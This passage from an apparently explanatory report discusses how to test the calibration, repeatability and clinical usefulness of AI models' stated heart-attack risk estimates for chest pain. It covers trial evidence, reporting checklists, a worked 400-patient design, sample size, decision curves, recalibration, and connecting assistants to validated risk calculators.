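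Scheduled updating can therefore make a harmful policy permanent. Van Amsterdam and colleagues criticize current regulation for this risk. The US Food and Drug Administration lets developers of medical AI describe some future updates when they first apply for approval, so they don't need a new approval for each one. But the monitoring in these plans focuses mainly on predictive performance, which can improve while patients do worse.

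Van Amsterdam and colleagues also consider a model that uses one yes-or-no fact about each patient, in a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. They prove that if the model is calibrated both before and after the hospital starts using it, then for each kind of patient, either the treatment stayed the same or treatment had no effect on the predicted outcome. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions.

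That conclusion is too strong when treatment itself has drawbacks. If an assistant keeps people with muscle pain at home, it won't change how many of them have heart attacks, but it will save them needless trips to hospital, so its predictions could stay calibrated and still be useful. The proof also doesn't directly cover people at home, since some would have gone to hospital without the assistant and others would not. It does mean that an unchanged slope after an assistant's launch isn't evidence that the assistant prevented any heart attacks.

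Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend measuring patients' outcomes directly, ideally in a cluster-randomised trial. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports such a trial in 16 Kenyan primary care facilities. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without help from a language model and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the model and 2.0% of the others.

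After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers concluded that any benefit was probably modest. The model's advice went to trained clinicians, so the trial doesn't show whether people with chest pain would fare better with an assistant at home.

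## How should a test of an assistant be designed?

Two published checklists each cover part of what is needed to test an assistant's stated risks. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that a study of a clinical prediction model should report. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) adapts that list for language models.

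| What the study should report | TRIPOD+AI | TRIPOD-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Why the sample was large enough | Yes | No |
| Calibration and clinical utility | Yes, as examples of performance measures | Not by name |
| Confidence intervals | Yes | No |
| Model version | Not explicitly | Yes |
| Prompts and settings such as temperature | No | Yes |
| Date of the answers, for closed models | No | Yes |
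| Variation between runs | No | Mentioned, without a method |
| Variation between users' wordings | No | No |

TRIPOD-LLM mentions "consistency of outputs" in an item on how researchers generated the text. Its item on quality measures also includes consistency, but that item applies to tasks such as summarising and answering questions, not to forecasting patients' outcomes. An expert panel meets every three months to consider changes, so later versions may fill these gaps.

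A team should use both checklists, but these cover only how a study is reported. A study that tested one prompt once on 50 patients could satisfy nearly every item by describing this accurately.

### The steps

A team designing a test can borrow from *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026), which separates three kinds of stability: between runs of one prompt, between prompts that mean the same thing, and between settings or model versions. Setting the temperature to zero addresses only the first, and not completely.

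The table combines this advice with the medical guidance. Steps marked as inferences follow from how assistants behave, but no guideline cited here recommends them.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the event, the action and the range of thresholds before seeing any results | Riley and colleagues; McKinney and colleagues |
| 2. Record the version, prompt, settings and dates, or state that they are unknown | Gallifant and colleagues; Lin |
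| 3. Use consecutive real patients with known outcomes, each in a new session | McKinney and colleagues |
| 4. Vary the wording and repeat each question | Lin; taking the wordings from patients is an inference |
| 5. Separate the variation between patients, wordings and runs | Lin; applying this to the calibration slope is an inference |
| 6. Report the slope for single answers and for averaged ones | Inference |
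| 7. Plot the average decision curve and its spread over wordings and runs | Inference |
| 8. Compare it with acting on everyone, acting on no one and a simple validated score | Standard practice for the first two; the score is an inference |

Fixing the plan in advance matters more than usual because a team can easily try twenty prompts and report the best one. Lin therefore recommends registering the plan publicly. Riley and colleagues advise setting the thresholds with clinicians and patient groups. For chest pain, the plan might specify a heart attack within 30 days as the outcome, a trip to hospital as the action, and thresholds from 0.5% to 3%. It should also include rules for handling refusals and answers of 0%.

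Lin recommends testing through a company's programming interface, where researchers can choose a version and fix the settings. But people at home use a web page or an app, which may draw on earlier conversations. A team that cares about those people could run the main test through the interface and repeat a sample of cases on the web page to see whether the results match. It should keep every raw answer, since the company may later withdraw the version. It should also check that its own software doesn't return a stored answer when a question is repeated, since that would make repeatability look perfect.

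McKinney and colleagues warn that published case reports may have been in the model's training data. They add that a record should contain only what was known at that point in the patient's care, because mentioning a stent fitted the next day, for example, would reveal the answer.

Patients are probably the best source of wordings. A hospital could ask people who arrive with chest pain to type what they would have told an assistant at home, then follow them for 30 days. Bean and colleagues found that language models playing the patient are a poor substitute. If the hospital plans to use one fixed prompt itself, it can test only that prompt, over repeated runs.

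### Measuring repeatability

In *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025) take the terms "repeatability" and "reproducibility" from draft guidance by the US Food and Drug Administration. Repeatability is agreement under the same conditions, and reproducibility is agreement under different conditions chosen in advance, in this case five prompts. They tested three models on 518 medical exam questions and 90 rare-disease cases, running each combination of model, prompt and question or case 100 times, for a total of 912,000 answers.

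With four of the five prompts, GPT-4's correct diagnoses on the exam questions were not significantly more or less repeatable than its wrong ones. A team therefore can't use the consistency of an answer as evidence that it is correct.

The design is useful for testing stated risks, but the scores are less useful. One score compares the meaning of whole answers, so two long answers could score as almost identical when their only difference is that one says "2%" and the other "20%". The other score averages how widely the model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens. For stated risks, it is simpler to calculate how much the numbers themselves vary across repeats, in log-odds.

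### A design with 400 patients, three wordings and three runs

Suppose a team recruits 400 consecutive patients with chest pain, about 42 of whom have a heart problem. The team describes each case to the assistant in three wordings and runs each wording three times, which gives 3,600 answers. The assistant is perfectly calibrated apart from noise. As in the earlier example, the variance in log-odds is 1 between patients, 0.25 between wordings and 0.05 between runs. The effect of a wording varies independently from patient to patient.

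The table gives approximate results for four analyses.

| Analysis | Expected slope | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One answer per patient | 0.77 | 0.45 to 1.09 |
| All 3,600 answers, treated as independent | 0.77 | 0.66 to 0.88 |
| All 3,600 answers, grouped by patient | 0.77 | 0.48 to 1.06 |
| Average of each patient's nine answers | 0.92 | 0.56 to 1.28 |

Treating the 3,600 answers as independent is a serious mistake, which Lin calls pseudoreplication. Each of the 400 patients has nine answers, so a single heart attack appears in nine rows of the spreadsheet. Ignoring this makes the interval for the slope little more than a third as wide as it should be. The interval then appears to rule out a slope of 1, but 400 patients are too few to do that.

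One way to get the correct interval is to draw bootstrap samples of whole patients, keeping each patient's nine answers together. The team fits the slope in each of perhaps 1,000 samples and takes the middle 95% of the slopes as the interval.

The eight extra answers per patient add little precision. All 3,600 answers are about as informative about the slope as single answers from just under 500 patients. The extra answers are mainly useful for showing why the slope is low. Averaging each patient's answers raises the slope here from 0.77 to 0.92, so most of the apparent overconfidence is noise.

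To measure each source of variation, the team can fit a second model to the stated risks alone:

stated log-odds = overall average + patient + wording + patient × wording + run

This is a model with crossed random effects, in which each term after the average has its own variance. The "wording" term is a shift shared by all patients, so it does not change the slope within that wording. The "patient × wording" term is needed because a wording can raise the reported risk for some patients and lower it for others. That term and the "run" term are the noise that lowers the slope.

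Three wordings are too few to estimate the shared shift, because the 95% interval for the standard deviation of three values runs from about half the estimate to six times it. Lin suggests at least 20 groups for a stable variance estimate, although that advice concerns comparisons between models. The team could draw each patient's three wordings from a pool of 60, which would use each wording for about 20 patients without increasing the number of queries.

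Resampling patients also can't show how different the slope would have been with another prompt. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, solve a similar problem for formulas built on limited data. They split the uncertainty in a performance measure into two parts:

total variance = variance between possible models + average sampling variance for one model

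In one example, a model predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. It was developed on 1,231 patients and validated on 1,717. The usual 95% interval for the calibration slope was 0.91 to 1.34, but allowing for uncertainty about the model widened it to 0.67 to 1.58. That uncertainty accounted for 78% of the variance in the slope but only 26% of the variance in net benefit at a threshold of 10%.

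A team could adapt this by treating each prompt as a separate model, provided it tested many more than three prompts. The team shouldn't add the independent variation between runs in the same way, because the ordinary interval already includes that variation.

### How many patients are enough?

With 400 patients, the interval for the slope is about 0.6 wide, too wide to distinguish a well-calibrated assistant from a badly overconfident one. Narrowing it to 0.3 would take about 1,800 patients if the assistant is asked about each one once, or nearly 1,500 if it is asked about each one nine times. Both numbers are higher than the 949 in the COVID-19 example described earlier, mainly because 43% of the patients in that example had the event, compared with about 10% here.

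Aiming for more precision may not be worthwhile. In the COVID-19 example, an interval of 0.2 would have required 2,137 patients, but Riley and colleagues found that the calibration curves became only slightly less variable. They recommend simulating such curves before the study to see how much the curves would vary near the thresholds that matter.

These calculations require a guess about how widely the predictions will spread. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) allows for uncertainty in such guesses. In its example, this raised the required sample size from 1,056 to 1,181, and the calibration slope determined both figures. A small pilot study would show how widely an assistant's stated risks spread and how repeatable they are. The pilot patients can count towards the final sample, as Riley and colleagues point out, though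 for an assistant this makes sense only if the version and prompt stay the same.

A study large enough to estimate the calibration slope can still be far too small to test a strict risk threshold. In the 400-patient design, only about 13 people would be told their risk is below 1%. Even if none of them had a heart problem, their real risk could still be as high as 20%. To show with 95% confidence that their risk was below 1%, the team would need about 300 such people, none with a heart problem. At the same rate, the team would have to recruit about 9,000 patients.

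### Decision curves for answers that vary

Running each of the three wordings three times gives nine decision curves. The team can plot their average and shade their range to show how much the result depends on the wording and the run. The team should show the uncertainty from the limited number of patients separately, because the nine curves could be nearly identical and still all depend on the same 42 heart problems.

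The team should also report how often two answers about the same patient fall on opposite sides of the threshold, because net benefit can hide arbitrary decisions.

A simple score is harder to beat than acting on everyone or no one, and a hospital may already be using one. The assistant and the score must be tested on the same patients, preferably with the same information. In an emergency department, the comparison could be the HEART score, with the assistant also given the electrocardiogram and troponin result. If the assistant receives only what a person could type at home, a fairer comparison is a score based on the history alone, or what people would have done without help.

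### Recalibrate the assistant or give it a calculator?

If the assistant's numbers are miscalibrated, a hospital can recalibrate them on its own patients, but the correction is only as precise as the study used to estimate it. With the 400-patient design, uncertainty in the slope alone means that a stated 1% could become anything from 0.8% to about 4% after correction. Correcting only the average is safer in a small study. A stated 10% would then have an interval from about 7% to 13%, although any error in the slope would remain.

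The hospital also has to repeat the work after each change to the model, prompt or settings, and whenever its patient population changes substantially.

An assistant can pass the patient's details to a validated risk calculator and report the result instead of estimating the risk itself. *Redefining digital health interfaces with large language models* (Imrie, Rauba and van der Schaar, 2025) tested this with GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The models were connected to QRisk3, which predicts cardiovascular disease within ten years, and to CHA2DS2-VASc, which scores the yearly risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. They could also look up the relevant research papers and British guidelines.

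| Questions about | With calculator and documents | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular risk (127 questions) | 126 correct with either model | 44% correct (GPT-4), 50% correct (GPT-4o) |
| Stroke risk (106 questions) | 104 correct | 79 correct |

These totals are limited evidence about risk estimates because only 10 of the 127 cardiovascular questions asked for a patient's risk, and another 10 asked how it would change if one of the patient's characteristics changed. GPT-4 answered all 20 correctly with the calculator and none without it, as expected, since it had no other way to run QRisk3. Most of the other questions were about how the score works or what the guidelines recommend, so much of the improvement came from the documents.

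Imrie and colleagues also asked each question only once. When they regenerated the single wrong answer about cardiovascular risk, the new answer was correct, so answers still varied between runs even with access to the tools. They didn't test badly posed questions, which are common when people describe their own symptoms.

When an assistant uses a calculator, the same inputs always give the same risk, but the assistant still chooses the inputs and explains the result. QRisk3 uses 21 facts about a person. If someone leaves one out, the assistant may ask for it, guess it or treat it as absent, and each choice can give a different risk. The assistant may also describe the same 3% risk as "low" in one conversation and "worth checking" in the next. The system built by Imrie and colleagues shows the user which tool it used and what it entered, so a clinician could catch a wrong input.

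The calculator itself may need recalibration, as the HEART score did in Istanbul. But updating the assistant doesn't undo that correction, which applies only to the calculator. After an update, the hospital only has to check that the assistant still enters the right values for a set of stored cases and reports the result faithfully. That check doesn't need patient outcomes, so it takes much less work than another calibration study.

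The calculator therefore seems the better choice for a hospital with a good score and the data to run it. It is less helpful to someone with chest pain at home, who doesn't have the electrocardiogram and troponin result that the HEART score needs. Unless a validated score based on symptoms and history is available, the assistant has to estimate the risk itself, and its estimates need to be recalibrated on people who described their symptoms in their own words.
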